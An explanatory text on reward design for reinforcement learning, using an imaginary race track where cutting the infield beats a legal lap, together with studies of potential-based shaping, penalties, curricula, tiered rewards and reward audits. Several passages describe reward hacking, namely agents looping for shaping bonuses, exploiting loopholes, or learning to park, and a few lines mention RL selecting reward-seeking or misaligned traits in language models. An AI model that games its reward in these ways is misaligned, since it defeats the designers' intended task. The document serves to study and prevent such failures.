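According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the return that the best policy would get from each state. On the imaginary track, a natural potential is minus the time that a skilled driver, at 20 metres per second, would still need:

Φ = −(metres of track left to the finish) / 20

The potential is −50 at the start and 0 at the finish. Because rewards on the track are not discounted, the shaping reward is the distance gained divided by 20. Adding the time cost gives the reward that Bári and colleagues derived from a reference lap, before they dropped the time term.

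| Conduct | Time-only reward | With the potential | With the potential and a penalty of 3 per second off the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal lap, skilled driver | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal lap, novice | −90 | −40 | −40 |
| Lap with a cut | −46 | +4 | −0.5 |
| No finish | −100 | −50 | −50 or less |

The potential adds 50 points to every return. A skilled driver now gets a reward of 0 at every step, so a positive or negative reward immediately indicates whether the agent is doing better or worse than that driver.

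The potential has to measure progress along the track. Many navigation tasks base it on straight-line distance to the goal, but on a circuit the finish line is usually also the starting line. With straight-line distance, a car on the starting grid would already have nearly the highest potential and would lose reward by driving away.

### Hints that preserve the wrong goal

The cut still beats the legal lap by 4 points after the designer adds the potential. The theorem guarantees that the best policies under the original reward stay best, whether or not the designer likes them. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for medical treatment, likewise notes that this guarantee is useful only if the base reward, which in that paper is whether the patient survives, already defines ideal behaviour.

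The designer also cannot use the potential to deter the car from cutting across the grass. If the grass has a potential 30 points lower than the tarmac beside it, the car loses 30 points when it drives onto the grass and gets them back when it returns to the track, so the lap still totals +4. The temporary loss might discourage an agent early in training, but the best policy is still to cut. The penalty of 3 points per second works because the car does not get those points back.

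Wurman and colleagues withheld the progress reward when the agent was off the track. This breaks the potential-based form, so it can change which lap is best. On the imaginary track, the lap with the cut would then total −1.5, and the skilled legal lap would total 0.

The gridworld boat race also needs a better base reward. Leike and colleagues note that its reward is not potential-based, which is one way to explain the loophole. But making the arrow tiles' rewards potential-based would remove the incentive to race as well as the incentive to cheat, because a full lap returns the boat to the cell where it started and so would earn nothing from the tiles. A reward for net clockwise movement would close the loophole and still encourage racing. The imaginary track doesn't have the problem of unrewarded laps, because the distance left to the finish distinguishes a car that has completed its lap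 from one that has not started.

### What to do when an episode ends

The proof requires the final state to have a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no later step subtracts what the last one added. Without this requirement, an agent could gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

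At the finish line of the imaginary track, the potential is already zero. If the car runs out of time before then, the designer has to set the potential to zero. Even a car that never moved then receives 50 points on the last step, because its potential rises from −50 to zero. A car that stopped after 900 metres has already earned 45 points and receives the other 5 on the last step, so both cars receive 50 points in total.

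This follows from the theorem, since the original reward scored both cars equally, but it removes much of the hint. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) drops the zero potential for this reason, which gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. On the imaginary track, doing so is safe when time runs out, because every car that finishes scores above −50 and no other car can. If each car keeps its last potential, the car that drove 900 metres gets −55 and the parked car gets −100.

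### Advice that does not fit the form

A potential depends on the state, but much of a racing instructor's advice concerns actions, such as braking before a certain bend. If the potential also depends on the action, each action's learned value is lowered by that action's potential, which can change the ranking of actions. To choose correctly, the agent has to add the potentials back before comparing actions.

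According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that converting advice into potentials can change the best policy after all. They proposed gradually reducing the shaping reward during training instead, so that only the original reward remains at the end. However, an agent that has already settled into a poor habit by then may not unlearn it.

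Other rewards give an agent points for being in a good state rather than for reaching one, like the lane-keeping rewards that Knox and colleagues found in driving research. The designer can easily convert such a reward by using it as the potential. With the converted reward, a car earns points once for moving towards the racing line and loses them if it drifts away, so parking on the line earns nothing more. Staying on the line is no longer part of the task, so the conversion is suitable only if the designer meant the original reward as a hint.

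The designer can also change the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential based on a model's judgements of images. The sum still cancels if each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added. Many modern training programs can break this condition because they store old steps and reuse them later, when the potentials may have changed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews when the guarantee still holds if old steps are reused or rewards are rescaled.

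### A hint as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. Suppose one Q-learning agent, like those in Jueng's grid, starts with a table of estimated returns set to zero and receives shaping rewards. Another receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts with Φ(s) for every action in state s. Given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amount at every step. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so both agents rank those actions in the same order.

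A potential is therefore a first guess that experience later corrects. In Jueng's grid, a potential that rises towards the goal might have helped when the pit was worth +5, because the goal was already the better destination. When the pit was worth +20, no potential could have made the goal the better destination.

A bad first guess can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if an agent's initial estimates are too low, the time it takes to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. On the imaginary track, a potential based on the novice's pace would start at −90, well below the −50 a skilled driver can achieve. An agent might then keep repeating the first lap that beats −90, because every action it has not tried still looks worse. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the best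 policies stay the same.

### What agents learned with and without potentials

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested how much the choice of hint matters in practice. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap, either in a wall or in a line of lava. Touching the lava ended the episode. The agent saw only an area five or seven cells wide around itself, and earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal within 324 steps.

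The experiment compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest open path, with a naive bonus that rewarded the agent for getting closer in a straight line but did not penalize it for moving away. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal, averaged over all of training and ten runs.

| Task and width of view | No hint | Naive bonus | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
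|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 cells | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 cells | 0.44 | not tested | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 cells | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 cells | 0.94 | not tested | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with the naive bonus. It went in loops, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two cells forever earns about 2 points after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The straight-line potential used the same distances, but most agents trained with it learned to reach the goal.

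On the lava task, the shortest-path potential helped a great deal, but the straight-line potential did not. Agents without hints failed mainly because they could not find the gap, and the shortest path leads through it. On the wall task, agents learned well without hints, so hints could add little. With the narrow view, the straight-line potential made learning measurably worse.

Both potentials also led agents into the lava more often early on. With the wider view, 53 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended there under the straight-line potential, against 29 per cent under the shortest-path potential and 23 per cent without a hint. The potentials were negative, but the lava had a potential of zero because it was a final state, so stepping into it earned an immediate reward. The total for the episode was still lower than for reaching the goal.

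The same thing can happen on the imaginary track if the episode ends when the car leaves the tarmac. A car that drives off after 2 seconds has a potential of −48, so it gains 48 points on the last step. An exit penalty of 50 still makes the legal lap best, but the 48-point gain offsets most of it, so the car loses only 2 points on that step.

On the wall task with the narrow view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, and their agents went round in loops until time ran out. One possible cause was a side effect of γ in the formula. With a negative potential, an agent that stands still earns a small positive reward, (γ − 1)Φ, at every step. On the imaginary track with γ = 0.99 per second, a car parked at the start would earn half a point per second. The discounted total for the episode is unaffected, but the extra reward may mislead a learning algorithm that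 uses only near-term rewards.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by raising all the potentials, so that standing still reduced the reward instead. Two of ten runs still failed, so this effect alone does not explain the loops, and the cause remains unknown. There were few runs, and the tasks were much simpler than driving, but the failures show that an agent can get stuck in a loop even when the reward makes reaching the goal the best policy.

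### A running robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared two ways of giving hints on a much harder problem, training a simulated two-legged robot to run and turn at requested speeds. The base reward measured how closely the robot matched those speeds and penalized jerky or forceful movements. Three hints encouraged it to stay upright, keep its body 0.6 metres above the ground and hold its legs symmetrically. The researchers either rewarded the robot directly for following these hints at every step or used the hints as potentials.

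The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but the results varied less between training runs. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based version performed much more consistently. With large weights, agents trained on the direct version followed the hints instead of running well. The hint to stay upright did the most damage, since a runner's body naturally leans and sways.

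The robot's height shows the same difference on a smaller scale. With direct rewards, it ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, very close to the target, while with potentials it ran at 0.639 metres and scored slightly higher on the base reward. Without hints, the robot had learned to run with its legs turned inward, and both versions corrected this. A true potential doesn't change which way of running is best, so it could have corrected the legs only by helping the robot find a better gait.

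However, Jeon and colleagues did not use true potentials. They left the discount factor γ out of the shaping formula because including it made training unstable, and they acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds. Their γ was 0.99, so the error was small. The agent gains 0.1 points instead of 0 from the round trip between potentials of 0 and 10. A designer who makes the same choice should check that the agent loses more ordinary reward by making such a trip than it gains from shaping.

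## Keeping the agent from settling on a shortcut before it finds the intended route

A penalty deters an agent from a shortcut only if the agent can already do something that scores better, and early in training it often cannot. In racing, for example, a reward that ranks clean laps above corner-cutting laps for a skilled driver can still teach a novice to cut corners, because the novice's attempts at a clean lap score lower.

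### The same penalty for a novice and a skilled driver

Suppose any lap on the imaginary track loses a flat 20 points if the car leaves the tarmac. A lap with the cut then loses 66 points instead of 46. This deters a skilled driver, who loses 50 on a legal lap, but not a novice, who loses 90. As with a monitor that catches every cut, the penalty has to exceed 4 points to deter the skilled driver and 44 to deter the novice.

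Novices also run wide by accident. If K is the penalty and q is the share of a novice's otherwise legal laps that include a slip, the legal route costs 90 + qK on average, and it beats the cut when

46 + K > 90 + qK, which means K > 44/(1 − q)

A novice who slips on half of these laps needs a penalty above 88. At exactly 88, both kinds of lap lose 134 points. A car that never moves loses only 100, because the episode ends after 100 seconds, so this novice does best by not driving.

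| Penalty | Lap with the cut | Novice legal lap, no slips | Novice legal lap, slips on half | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 96 | 90 | 115 | 100 |
| 100 | 146 | 90 | 140 | 100 |

No penalty makes legal driving the best choice for the novice who slips on half its laps. It does best to cut when the penalty is below 54 and to park when it is above 54. A penalty can make legal driving the best choice only for a novice who slips on fewer than about 18 per cent of laps. Yet a skilled legal lap has a cost of 50 whatever the penalty, and it is the best policy at any penalty from 5 upwards. The novice hasn't found that policy yet, and neither cutting nor parking teaches it to drive the bend.

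Part of the trouble comes from penalizing a brief slip as much as a full cut. If the designer instead penalizes each second on the grass, and an accidental slip lasts 0.2 seconds, a penalty above 31.4 points per second is enough. At 31.4, both kinds of lap lose about 93 points, which is still less than the agent would lose by parking. This change is worth making first, but it assumes that accidents are short. A novice agent that spins may spend longer on the grass than the 1.5 seconds the cut takes.

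### Making it expensive to stand still

The designer can also deduct reward for failing to finish. With a flat penalty of 100, the novice loses an average of 140 points on legal laps, so deducting more than 40 points for not finishing makes driving better than parking. This deduction applies only to unfinished episodes, so it doesn't change the ranking of finished laps.

It assumes that the novice can finish. An agent that never finishes the course within 100 seconds incurs the charge whatever it does, and driving may add the off-course penalty, so parking is still its best choice.

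A reward for progress avoids this, because every metre driven on the track earns something. If episodes last a fixed 100 seconds and the car earns 1 point per metre of centreline progress, with nothing for progress made on the grass, a parked car earns 0. The novice who slips on half its laps earns 1,111 − 0.56K points by driving legally and 1,935 − 2.17K by cutting. Any penalty K between about 509 and 2,000 points per lap makes legal driving score higher than either parking or cutting, whereas no penalty worked for the same novice on the same track when the reward counted only time.

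On a real road, standing still is sometimes the right choice. Knox and colleagues assume that anyone with a stake would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive certain to end in a collision. A penalty for idling that is harmless in a simulator could make the reward function favor the collision.

### Starting from a competent policy

Starting with an agent that already drives decently removes most of the problem. A policy that laps legally in 60 seconds and slips on one lap in ten needs a penalty of only about 16 to prefer the legal route, so the original penalty of 20 would be enough. The designer can get such a policy by training the agent to imitate recorded laps, or by letting a conventional controller guide it at first.

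*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One example is IPP-RL, a framework that combines imitation with reinforcement learning and takes steering signals from a path-following controller. Such combinations are still relatively rare in the sample. More than 80 per cent of the papers used model-free methods, which learn from experience without building a model of how the car and its surroundings behave. The review lists sparse rewards and safety guarantees as problems that are still unsolved.

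A competent start matters because training reinforces only what the agent tries. Consider a policy that cuts with probability p and otherwise drives a legal lap. The simplest policy-gradient method, which changes a policy in the direction that raises its expected return, shifts the preference for cutting in proportion to

p(1 − p)(G_cut − G_legal)

where G_cut and G_legal are the returns of the two laps. With a penalty of 20, the difference in returns is +24 for a novice who never slips and −16 for a skilled driver. The same reward function therefore makes cutting more common in one agent and less common in the other.

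The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent cuts on half its laps and about 0.01 when it cuts on 99 in 100. The correction is therefore about 25 times weaker once the agent has settled on the cut, even if it drives its rare legal laps well. It is unlikely to do so, because it practises the bend on only one lap in a hundred.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines the same dependence on the starting point in language models, studying how a model's properties before heavy reinforcement learning affect what that training does to it. One of its three themes is "rich-get-richer dynamics". By the time heavy reinforcement learning begins, a model has learned from a large body of text and usually from worked examples, so it is already competent at many tasks but may also have bad habits that training can amplify.

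A behaviour that is rare at the start of training can still become common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should select for reward-seeking reasoning. The less likely this reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training tasks must be for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that some motivations may win because the reward they bring improves faster with practice. On the imaginary track, practice can take 40 seconds off the legal lap, but only slowly, while the cut needs no practice.

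*Shaping the exploration of the motivation space matters* makes the related point that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. These arguments are mostly theoretical. They give a designer good reason to check the starting policy, but no figure for how competent that policy has to be.

Starting from demonstrations also requires demonstrators who did not take the shortcut themselves, because the agent will copy whatever they did. The agent must then retain the copied skill through the first stage of reinforcement learning. If it begins with a good policy but untrained estimates of future reward, it can unlearn the policy before the estimates become useful.

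### Practising chosen situations

On an imaginary track, a skilled driver takes one bend in 5.5 seconds and a novice takes it in 45.5, while every driver covers the rest of the lap in 44.5 seconds. If practice episodes start just before the bend and end just after it, the novice gets about twice as many attempts at the bend as it would by driving full laps for the same time. As the novice approaches the skilled pace, this rises to about nine times as many.

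But practice does not change the reward. The cut still saves the novice 44 seconds, so the agent will practise cutting if the grass is open. The designer has to wall off the infield during these episodes, which requires knowing where the shortcut is. The simulator must also be able to start a car anywhere on the track.

Wurman and colleagues trained their agent in chosen situations to solve what they call the exposure problem. Some skills are hard to practise because the opportunity depends on other cars. One example is the slingshot pass, in which a driver follows an opponent closely down a long straight, gains speed in its slipstream and then pulls out to overtake. The chance to do this may come a few times in a race or never. If the opponent always drives on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human who keeps left can easily block it.

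A retired competitive Gran Turismo driver helped the researchers pick out a few situations on each track that were probably decisive. They then trained the agent on randomly varied versions of these situations. The Circuit de la Sarthe had eight scenarios: five on the full track, with between zero and seven opponents nearby, and three limited to the starting grid, the slipstream straight and the final chicane. In the slipstream scenarios, simple controllers kept the opponents on chosen paths, such as the left side of the road.

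Wurman and colleagues used all the scenarios throughout training and report that they did not need to order them from easy to hard. They sampled the stored experience so that every kind of situation stayed represented. In races between two teams of four, where the teams share 39 points, removing the slipstream scenarios lowered the team's average score from 19.73 to 18.57. Removing those scenarios and also keeping all the experience in one store lowered it to 16.73.

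There are good reasons to mix the scenarios instead of ordering them. An agent may lose the skill it learned in one stage after moving to the next, and habits that worked in an easy stage may be wrong in a later one. Even with slipstream practice throughout training, the agent's success on a slipstream test rose and fell, which Wurman and colleagues attributed to changes in the stored experience. Its success would probably have fallen further if the practice had stopped.

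The result doesn't show that training on scenarios in sequence is useless, though. The ablations removed scenarios, but none tested the mixture against the same scenarios in order. The agent also received a progress reward from its first metre and learned to get round a track within a few hours. An agent that receives no reward until it finishes a lap may still need to start with something easier.

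### Raising penalties as the driver improves

Another kind of sequence keeps the situations the same and changes the penalty. Knox and colleagues discuss this for collisions in autonomous driving, starting from an argument for lenient penalties. If the penalty for a crash is as large as it should be, an unskilled agent may correctly learn that it is not safe enough to drive, and then never move. On this view, the penalty should be smaller so that the agent gathers experience.

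They object that no single lenient penalty works throughout training. Whether a penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives, so the penalty would have to rise as the agent improved. But the true reward function describes the task, which does not change as the agent improves. An agent trained to the end on a lenient reward learns to accept whatever level of risk that reward allows.

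Their remedy follows their general advice to write down the true reward separately, with the risk tolerance that people would want on a real road. Leniency is temporary shaping on top of that reward. The collision weight starts small and rises to its true value as the policy improves. The shaping then ends, and the best policies are those of the true reward. Their case for this remedy is an argument, not an experimental result, and they give a good starting policy as the alternative.

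The proposal suits crashes better than the cut. Leniency towards crashes lets the agent practise driving, because crashes are a by-product of trying to drive. But the cut replaces the hard part of the lap, so an agent that is allowed to take it practises cutting instead. If the penalty on the imaginary track rises slowly from zero, the novice that slips on half its laps cuts until the penalty reaches 54 and then parks, so it never has a reason to learn the bend. The multiplier in constrained training also starts low and rises, so it can cause the same problem.

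The two limits on the penalty move in opposite directions as the driver improves:

| Legal lap time | Laps with a slip | Penalty needed to deter the cut | Parking beats legal driving above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 1 in 2 | 88 | 20 |
| 70 s | 1 in 4 | 32 | 120 |
| 50 s | 1 in 20 | 4.2 | 1,000 |

As the agent improves, it can tolerate a larger penalty, which Knox and colleagues say of collisions, but it also needs a smaller one to stay off the infield.

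A designer can make gradual penalties work here by first walling off the infield. With a penalty of 10, the novice loses 95 points on an average legal lap and 100 by parking, so it drives. Once it laps in 70 seconds and slips on one lap in four, the designer can raise the penalty to 40 and remove the wall. The agent then loses 80 points on an average legal lap, 86 by cutting and 100 by parking. Training must continue after the wall is gone, because the agent has never been able to cut and hasn't learned how many points it would lose by doing so.

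Choosing when to raise a penalty requires some measure of how the agent is doing. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) goes further and recomputes the whole reward for the learner's current policy. Its criterion uses a target policy to compare each action with the learner's average action, and gives most weight to actions the learner takes often. For a learner that starts by acting at random, the first reward targets the worst action and the next targets the second worst. The method assumes that someone already has a target policy and can say how much worse each action is.

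### Choosing rewards that are easy to learn from

Reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ in how fast an agent learns it. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) sampled about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid where an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. Only 5,000 made the intended policy optimal, and an agent using Q-learning learned that policy much faster with some of these than with others.

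They use two quantities to explain the difference. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A wide gap lets the agent choose correctly even when its estimates are poor. The subjective discount is the smallest discount factor at which the intended policy is optimal and stays optimal at every value up to the actual discount factor. If it is low, the agent can find the right action by looking only a few steps ahead.

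Jueng's grid with a reward of +5 for the pit illustrates the second quantity. At Jueng's γ of 0.95, the goal was the better destination, but below about 0.854 the pit would have been better. The reward was correct, but it favored the goal only for an agent that gave enough weight to fairly distant rewards.

Sowerby and colleagues found rewards with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. It makes the action gap as wide as possible, at both the real and the subjective discount, while keeping every reward between −1 and 1. On the lava grid, the original rewards were −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for lava. The program changed these to −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1. With the new rewards, the agent's preferred action was the intended one on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, up from 83,666. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, rather than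 the lowest possible one.

Further tests used a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end:

- Penalising every step taught the agent faster than rewarding only the goal. If all estimates start at zero, each action the agent has tried looks worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones.
- With subgoals every three states, rewards that rose towards the goal sped up learning. Giving every subgoal the same reward made learning slower than having no subgoal rewards at all.
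- Giving every state its own reward helped when the action gap was wide and did much worse when it was close to zero.

The first result applies to the novice. An agent that starts with a table of zeros and learns that the cut loses 66 points will prefer any route it has not tried, because its estimate for that route is still zero. It will therefore try the legal line before settling on a route. This is not guaranteed with a neural network, because lowering its estimate for one action can also lower its estimates for actions the agent has never taken.

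The method requires knowing the intended action in every state and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A designer who knew all this for a racing car would have little need for reinforcement learning. The tests also covered only environments small enough to represent in a table. For practical use, the pattern of the rewards is more instructive than the linear program.

### Tiered rewards

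The same three researchers, with Shreyas Sundara Raman, later looked for a rule that needs less knowledge. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) sorts states into tiers from worst to best and gives every state in a tier the same reward. The simplest case has three tiers: obstacles, background and goals. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the run.

One policy counts as better than another, or dominates it, if at every moment it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some moment it is strictly better on at least one of these measures. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. If one policy reaches the goal more often than a more cautious one but also hits more obstacles, neither dominates the other, so the choice between them stays open.

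Ranking lava below background and background below the goal is not enough. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards in this order on the lava grid with γ = 0.9. For 90.5 per cent of them, some other policy dominated the one that earned the most reward. One bad example gives −1 for lava, −0.9 per background step and 0 for the goal. Wandering for ever earns a discounted total of −9, so an agent can gain by stepping into the lava and ending the run.

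A tiered reward rules this out by requiring

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the value of staying in the background for ever. When the condition holds, reaching a goal later lowers the return, and reaching an obstacle later raises it. A policy that dominated another would therefore earn a higher return, so no policy can dominate the one with the highest return. That policy is Pareto-optimal in any environment with these tiers, and the designer doesn't need to know how the environment responds to actions.

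Suppose the imaginary track has no time limit, the run ends when the car leaves the tarmac, and γ is 0.99 per second. The background reward is −1 per second, so staying on the track for ever is worth −100. With 0 points for finishing, the designer has to set the penalty for leaving the track above 100 points to make leaving worse than staying. Unlike every threshold in the novice's arithmetic, this one does not depend on how well the agent drives.

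Even with the guarantee, a novice can score higher by parking than by driving. Suppose it finishes half its laps in 90 seconds and slides off the track after 45 seconds on the others. If the penalty for leaving the track is 110 points, driving is worth about −83 on average, which beats −100 for parking. If the penalty is 1,000, driving is worth about −366 on average, so parking is better. Both rewards satisfy the condition, because a parked car never hits an obstacle and a policy that sometimes does cannot dominate it. A designer who wants the novice to drive should keep the penalty close to the threshold.

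With more than three tiers the rewards have to spread out quickly. The rule becomes

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0

where tier k is the goal and the only tier that ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the rewards for six tiers could be 0 for the goal and then −1, −11, −111, −1,111 and −11,111. The best policy works like a ratchet, moving up through the tiers as fast as it can and avoiding falling back. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other policy can match it on avoiding the bottom tier while also reaching every other tier at least as early and as often, with an improvement somewhere.

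The designer still has to assign the tiers, and the guarantee applies to whatever tiers are assigned, even if they don't describe good driving. Tiers based on the distance left to the finish would favour the cut, as centreline progress does. Basing them on checkpoints passed in order would avoid this, provided one checkpoint lies on the stretch that the cut skips.

### How well tiered rewards worked

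In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. Each number of flags collected, from zero to four, was a tier, and the goal was the sixth. Q-learning learned fastest from the tiered reward. It was slower with −1 per step and +1 at the goal, and slower by orders of magnitude when the tiers were added to that reward as potential-based shaping. The shaping gave a small positive reward for staying within a tier, which removed the agent's incentive to explore. Setting the initial value estimates very high reduced this slowdown, but the agent still learned faster from the tiered reward.

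Agents trained with tiered rewards also learned fastest in three navigation tasks with image input and a neural network. In the task with four connected rooms, agents trained with reward shaping were ahead early on, and the results varied widely between the 30 runs.

Adding tiers helped in most tests, but in the four rooms five tiers worked best and more slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because they had to scale all the rewards into the range from −1 to 0, which left the rewards of the better tiers so close to zero that the network could barely distinguish them. They had already lowered γ to 0.5 in these tests to reduce the problem. With γ at 0.99, as on the imaginary track, each tier has to be about 100 times worse than the one above it, so a circuit with ten checkpoints would be infeasible without a better way of scaling the rewards.

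The proofs cover only the best policies, so the evidence that agents learn faster comes from experiments. Those experiments all used small grids, and none included a route like the cut, which reaches the finish sooner but isn't the route the designer wants.

### Which behaviours training makes more common

To choose between these remedies, a designer needs to know which training pressures lead the agent to take the shortcut. In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It is meant to identify which ones favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change the cause. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines for language models.

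On the imaginary track, the trait would be cutting, measured as the share of laps with a cut. That share rises under a penalty of 2, where the reward is misspecified and even a skilled driver gains 2 points by cutting. It also rises under a penalty of 20 if the agent is still a novice. In that case, a higher penalty may only teach the agent to park.

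## Testing a reward function before and after training

A designer can find many faults in a reward function by hand before training an agent. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks and applied them to published rewards for autonomous driving. Four of the checks reveal definite faults: unsafe shaping, a wrong order of preference, the wrong risk tolerance, and loopholes that an agent can learn to exploit. The other four reveal only warning signs: missing attributes (outcomes the reward ignores), redundant attributes (outcomes it counts twice), an incomplete specification, and tuning by trial and error.

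Knox and colleagues gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from specialist driving venues. This gave them 19 papers, none newer than 2020. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the authors for missing details.

### Writing down the whole task

A reviewer should check the specification first, because the other checks depend on it. To calculate a return, the reviewer needs the reward function, the discount factor, the rules that end an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers gave all four.

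The specification should also cover any change the training program makes to the reward before the agent receives it. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range. Suppose a collision loses 1,000,000 points and reaching the goal earns 1. If the program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision loses only 1 point, the same amount that reaching the goal earns.

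Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting because they think that in most papers discounting is meant to help the learning algorithm, not to show that later outcomes matter less. A reviewer should also calculate returns with the discount factor used in training, because the agent maximizes the discounted return. In Jueng's grid, discounting alone made the pit the better destination for some values of the pit's reward.

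### Separating outcomes from hints

The reviewer then marks each term of the reward as either an outcome the designer wants or a hint about how to achieve it. A hint passes if it has a form known to be safe, such as potential-based shaping, or if the designer can argue persuasively that it will do no harm. On the imaginary track, the penalties for time and for going off course measure outcomes. A potential based on the remaining distance is a safe hint, but a bonus for every second near the racing line is unsafe.

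Thirteen papers clearly rewarded hints, and two more arguably did. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of the eight separated its hints from its true reward or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy. Only three reported the returns of their trained agents. Without the returns, a reader who learns that an agent often crashed cannot tell whether it learned badly or learned exactly the behavior that was rewarded.

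Once the shaped and true rewards are separate, Knox suggests plotting the total of each during training. If the shaped total keeps rising while the true total stalls, the agent is probably collecting the extra rewards meant as hints instead of getting better at the task.

### Ranking a few laps by hand

The preference check uses two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way. The reviewer calculates both returns and checks whether the better trajectory scores higher. One pair ranked in the wrong order is enough to show a fault in the reward function, and the fault is serious if people strongly prefer the lower-scoring trajectory.

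Knox and colleagues compared a parked car with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They treated the parked car as the better trajectory, but a reward function can score the crashing car higher. In an example from Knox's slides, the crashing car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point for the crash, for a total of +3, while the parked car gets 0.

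Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven gave the crash the higher return. Another reward from Knox's slides, by Min, Kim and Huh (2019), has a similar ratio of driving reward to crash penalty. It gives (v − 40)/40 points per step at a speed of v km/h and deducts 10 for a collision. At 60 km/h a car gains half a point per step, so 20 steps of driving offset the penalty for one crash.

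For the imaginary track, the list needs at least four behaviors: a skilled legal lap, a lap with the cut, an early exit and idling. For the early exit, suppose hitting an outer barrier ends the episode and a car can reach the barrier in 2 seconds, spending the last second on grass. The designer would rank the legal lap above everything else, and hitting the barrier below both cutting and idling. Whether cutting is worse than idling is debatable, so the designer leaves that pair out and keeps the other five.

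| Penalties added to the time cost | Legal lap | Cut | Early exit | Idling | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | −46 | −2 | −100 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 per second off the track | −50 | −50.5 | −5 | −100 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 per second off the track, 50 for the barrier | −50 | −50.5 | −55 | −100 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 per second off the track, 100 for the barrier | −50 | −50.5 | −105 | −100 | 5 of 5 |

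The off-course penalty corrects the pair the designer was worried about, but driving into the barrier still scores highest. With a barrier penalty of 50, the legal lap scores highest, but hitting the barrier still scores higher than idling. A penalty of 100 puts all five pairs in the right order.

The check covers only the laps on the list. With the same penalty of 3 per second, a car that crosses the infield at 30 m/s gets a return of −48.5, which is higher than the legal lap's, as the comparison of speed-dependent penalties showed. So the reviewer should include faster, slower and shorter versions of each known shortcut.

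### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward can rank success, idling and a crash correctly and still favour reckless driving, because real policies succeed on some trips and crash on others. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. The value of p that solves this equation is the indifference point. Above it, an agent earns more by driving than by staying parked.

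If success is worth 100, idling 0 and a crash −900, then driving and idling have the same expected reward when 100p = 900(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This gives p = 0.9. To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance per crash. At 90 per cent, there are on average nine successful trips for every crash. If each successful trip is 10 km and a crash happens halfway through a trip, the car covers 9 × 10 + 5 = 95 km per crash.

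| Return for a crash | Success rate at indifference | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 50% | 15 km |
| −900 | 90% | 95 km |
| −10,000 | 99.0% | 1,005 km |
| −1,000,000 | 99.99% | 100,005 km |

A crash penalty nine times the value of a successful trip can still be too small, because few people would get into a car that crashes every 95 km.

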